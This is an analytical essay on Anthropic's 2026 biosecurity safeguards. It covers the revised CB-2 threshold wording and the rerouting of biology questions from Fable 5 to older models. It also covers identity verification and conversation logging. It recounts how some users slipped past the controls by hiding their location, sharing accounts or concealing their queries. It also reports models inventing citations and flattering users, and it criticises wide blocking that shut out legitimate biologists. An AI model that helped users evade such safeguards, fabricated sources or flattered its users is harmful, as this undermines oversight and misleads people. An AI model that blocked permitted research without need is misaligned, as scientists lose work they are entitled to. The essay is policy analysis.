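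Anthropic found these users because they were hiding their location or sharing accounts. It banned the researchers in the fourth and fifth cases for breaking its regional rules, so it didn't have to decide whether their biology work was dangerous. A scientist at a respected institution in a supported country, with an ordinary account, would have given Anthropic much less reason to look. The five cases may therefore be poor examples of the experts who are hardest to detect.

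They also do not show that Claude brought anyone closer to a weapon. Anthropic presents them as evidence that researchers linked to certain states routinely evade its controls for dual-use work, and says they are not evidence of an imminent threat.

But a few examples are enough to show that something can happen. None of the five accounts involves a universal jailbreak, and in three of them the safeguards allowed most or all of the work. Making universal jailbreaks impossible would not have changed those three cases.

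Anthropic concludes that a guard cannot reliably identify intent in highly technical work, so the company needs to know who its users are and keep records of what they do. It had already adopted both policies when it published the cases, and outsiders can't check its account because it withheld the details. The conclusion still seems right, because in dual-use research people can ask the same question for different reasons, and a guard that reads only the question can't tell them apart.

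### February's doubts about a wider guard

The CBRN-4 threshold in Anthropic's 2025 policy already covered help to state weapons programmes. By February 2026, Anthropic had replaced it with CB-2, which concerned new chemical or biological weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Its main example of an attacker was a moderately resourced team backed by experts.

Anthropic rated this risk as low in February, "but with substantial uncertainty". It thought a well-resourced group might try to design such a weapon, might succeed and might use it, but that all three happening was highly unlikely. It had not extended its safeguards to cover this threat, and relied on continuing to test what its models could do.

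The reason was that blocking every use that might help to design a new weapon would also block much of the medical research that Anthropic hoped its models would speed up. The company was not sure that any way of making the risk very low would do society more good than harm. The same trade-off had kept the original safeguards narrow, but it was harder here because the blocked users would be the scientists with the most to gain.

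Anthropic's case for low risk therefore depended on what Opus 4.6 couldn't do, and the test results were mixed. The model scored 0.603 on questions about creative engineering of harmless organisms, while people with biology PhDs scored 0.14. Experts who probed it for two days found it sped up their research and widened its scope, but it invented citations, flattered its users and had trouble telling good ideas from implausible ones. Anthropic admitted it hadn't yet worked out in detail which kinds of help would matter most to such an attacker.

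The position was defensible for a model with those weaknesses, but it left the company with few alternatives if the next model didn't have them.

### A model that helps experts more

The next model, Claude Mythos Preview, came in April. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to nearly match leading experts at predicting and designing biological sequences. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, mainly because of the model's skill at hacking.

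The company also asked biologists with PhDs to use the model to construct a scenario for a biological catastrophe. Neither they nor the model working alone produced a plan without critical shortcomings. More specialised experts, however, could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios. Anthropic took this as support for the view that the model is a "powerful force-multiplier of existing capabilities".

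The contrast doesn't show how much the model contributed, since the specialists might have done as well without it. But if a model acts as a force multiplier, it gives the largest benefit to people who already know the most. That would be a problem for the novice assumption, because safeguards aimed at beginners would miss these people.

Anthropic still judged that Mythos Preview was below the CB-2 threshold and that the risk from new weapons would stay low even if everyone could use the model. It cited the model's weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning and in choosing between hypotheses. The model also tended to overcomplicate experiments and was bad at ranking feasible plans above infeasible ones. Anthropic was less sure how much the model might speed up people who already had the expertise to develop weapons.

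### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

Under the February wording, a model would cross the CB-2 threshold if it could "significantly help" an expert-backed team make and use an extremely powerful new weapon. In the April system card, Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already did this, because they made scientists more productive in general. It said it would probably revise the wording.

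Anthropic had meant the CB-2 threshold to mark a major change in what attackers could do, comparable to having a world-leading expert constantly available. An earlier version of the policy had similarly described a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists that could come close to matching a first-class state weapons programme. Anthropic argued that if any gain in productivity were enough, CB-2 would be no different from CB-1, since a model that can guide a novice will also save an expert some time.

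Anthropic changed the threshold's wording on May 26, 2026, in version 3.3 of its policy, "to better track the threat model of concern". According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas' public record of changes to companies' terms, a model must now be able to "functionally substitute" for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic describes this as a clarification, not a change of substance.

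The old wording was too loose to be useful. A word processor helps a weapons team a little, and a good search engine helps it more, so any threshold based on help needs a defined limit. Anthropic had also announced the problem and its intended solution seven weeks before it made the change.

But the same model can meet one wording and not the other. If a state laboratory already employs every specialist it needs, a model that lets them work three times as fast helps them significantly but doesn't substitute for any of them. Another laboratory might lack one rare specialist whose job a model can do. The new wording fits the second case much better than the first, so it gives less weight to speeding up existing experts, the part of the risk Anthropic had been least sure about in April.

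The difference mattered two weeks later. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the new model as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it did not cross CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In the same passage, it said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the February wording, it would have been hard to say that and still place the model below the threshold.

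gentic.news, an AI news site, summarises a related criticism. A threshold that describes only the end point makes "not crossed" the likely finding until a model has the complete ability, even as evidence of danger builds up. Intermediate warning levels would put the burden the other way. The same criticism notes that Anthropic added safeguards against new weapons even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold, much as it had applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 before knowing whether the model required it.

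The best defence of Anthropic's conduct is that it did not use the new wording to avoid protecting the model, and the safeguards it introduced in June were far broader than any it had used before. But the threshold no longer explains the company's decisions. If Anthropic adds strong safeguards below CB-2 because it feels uneasy, it could also remove them once it is reassured, and outsiders would have no fixed standard on which to base an objection.

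The label still matters because Anthropic recommends that the industry hold models above CB-2 to a higher standard. Even well-staffed attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak such a model reliably or to cause a catastrophe with its stolen weights. That would probably require a demanding security level defined by RAND. Because Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 is below the CB-2 threshold, it does not have to argue that it meets this standard.

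The judgment also depends heavily on opinion. In April Anthropic said its assessments of what models can do increasingly relied on subjective views, because the models had reached the top of many objectively scored tests. Its assessment of chemical weapons drew on only two outside experts. "Functionally substitute" is a clearer idea than "significantly help", but somebody still has to decide when a model is as good as a world-leading specialist, and few people are qualified to judge.

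### Blocking almost all of biology

When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public in June, it was "no longer certain" that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons was enough. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that the company had become concerned about well-resourced attackers who wanted help with very risky research, and that its models had become better at real scientific tasks.

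One test involved a harmless virus that doctors use to carry gene therapies into the body. The models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished data from a company that develops such treatments. Mythos-class models did better than systems built specifically to analyse proteins, although Anthropic had not trained them for this task. The skill is valuable for gene therapy, but it might also help someone design a dangerous virus. Shell assembly is the simplest property of this kind to predict, so the result is only an early sign of what such models could do.

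Anthropic responded by redirecting most biology and chemistry questions from Fable 5 to an older model, Opus 4.8. A few months earlier, Anthropic had doubted that safeguards against new weapons could be worth their drawbacks. Fable 5's greater ability explains part of the change, since a larger danger justifies accepting larger drawbacks.

The new design also made each block less disruptive. It passes a blocked question to Opus 4.8 instead of refusing it, so the user loses only the difference between the two models. Less than 5% of sessions triggered any of Fable 5's safeguards at launch, including those against hacking. Anthropic said the alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months while it made the safeguards more precise.

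The same design limits what the wide block can achieve. By August, Fable 5 was passing blocked questions to Opus 5, which had written the grant application in the third case. A similar request to Fable 5 would probably have produced a similar application. The wide block keeps unknown users from using the strongest Anthropic model for biology, but they can still get whatever help the second-best model provides.

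Anthropic cut these diversions by about 85% in August by narrowing a safety margin of harmless questions that the safeguards had also caught at launch. It kept the block on harmful and dual-use questions, including those on virology, toxicology and molecular design. The change therefore helped patients and students a great deal but did little for professional biologists. Serious research probably made up a much larger share of the remaining 15% of diversions than it had of the original total.

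Anthropic has continued to offer a guarded model to everyone and a less restricted one to approved users. According to the software firm IntuitionLabs, Anthropic applied the same expanded limits on dual-use biology to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which covers the generation released in November 2026, describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is available to anyone and has safeguards that block or limit what it does in risky areas such as biology, while Mythos 5.2 is available only to vetted organisations.

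### What legitimate biologists lost

The wide block frustrated scientists from the start. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash to the launch of Fable 5 when people learned that it would reroute questions about biological and chemical research. The trade publication attributes the complaints to AI researchers, but biologists had the most to lose, and Anthropic had expected to frustrate them. In August the company acknowledged that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

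Anthropic had advertised the model's value for this work. It reported that its protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and that nine of 14 protein targets in one study had yielded strong candidates for further investigation. Its scientists also preferred the model's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. *Claude accelerates protein design* presents the company's results with both Mythos and Opus models, and notes that life science research was "currently blocked in our most capable model".

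For a while, Anthropic's own biologists could use abilities that most university and hospital laboratories couldn't. The company had a non-commercial reason for this, which was that it knew its own staff and could watch what they did. A scientist outside might still find it hard to accept that a company was publishing discoveries made with a tool it considered too dangerous to share. Blocked access was a bigger obstacle than money, since Anthropic offered researchers up to $50,000 in credits per project, but the credits didn't give them access to blocked subjects.

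Nobody has measured how much research the block delayed. A tenfold gain on some early steps doesn't make a drug arrive ten times sooner, because clinical trials and regulatory review take most of the time. But a block that delays useful treatments also leads to deaths, even though nobody can identify the patients, and a fair cost-benefit test would have to include those deaths.

Judging by the newest models' scores, the safeguards seem to limit scientists mainly in a few specialities. On a broad set of scientific computing tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the 0.7-point gap to the safeguards, but a difference that small would matter little to a physicist, for example. For designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, Anthropic lists a score of 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 but none for Fable 5.2.

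With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% on the protein task, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1. Within one generation, a cheaper model had surpassed Mythos 5.1 at an ability Anthropic had kept for approved users. If Anthropic restricted that ability in Mythos 5.1 because it was dangerous, it has the same reason to restrict it in Opus 5.5. A broad restriction therefore tends to cover more models as they improve, and more biologists will run into it unless they have another way to get access.

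### Checking the person as well as the question

Through its Life Sciences Verification Program, Anthropic gives approved professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are more permissive about biology than the public's. That the program includes Opus and Sonnet suggests that the ordinary versions of those models also block some work that professionals need.

In June Anthropic planned for the programme to offer a small number of researchers the new model with its biology and chemistry guards removed and its hacking guards still on. The programme was invitation-only at the time of Mythos 5.1, according to IntuitionLabs. With Mythos 5.2, life scientists can apply. The programme now offers "a refined set of safeguards", so approval loosens the biology guards but may not remove them.

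Verifying users provides information that a classifier guard can't get from their questions. Suppose 100,000 scientists ask a model about dual-use research, and ten of them want to make a weapon. If they all ask the same kinds of question, a guard must either block nearly everyone or let nearly everyone through. Now suppose Anthropic checks their identities and employers, and approves 80% of the honest scientists and 20% of the attackers. About 80,000 scientists can then do their research with the model, and eight of the ten attackers are left with the weaker model.

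In this invented example, about 20,000 honest scientists remain shut out, probably including students, people at small institutions and anyone in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve. The two attackers who pass have better access than a jailbreak would have given them, and they keep it until somebody notices. Someone could also steal an approved user's account, as with the earlier exemptions from the guards.

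Anthropic therefore combines verification with its 30-day record of conversations, which it has required since June for all Mythos-class models, including Fable. The first of the September cases illustrates the need for records, because the platform had hidden its customers' questions by using a service that kept no data. For legitimate companies that want the same privacy, Anthropic plans a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which automated monitoring would run on records that stay in the customer's own systems. This should make the programme acceptable to more laboratories, but Anthropic's staff might find it harder to investigate a suspicious pattern when the customer holds the data.

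Identity checks work best against people who have to lie about who they are. All the users in the September cases concealed their location or used someone else's access, and a careful check would probably have turned most of them away. A scientist in a programme like Biopreparat would be much harder to catch, because they would have a real job and laboratory and would sincerely believe their work was defensive. To stop that person, Anthropic would have to judge the institution behind them. In the first case, the plan to use a military institute, together with the virus research, prompted the company to look further.
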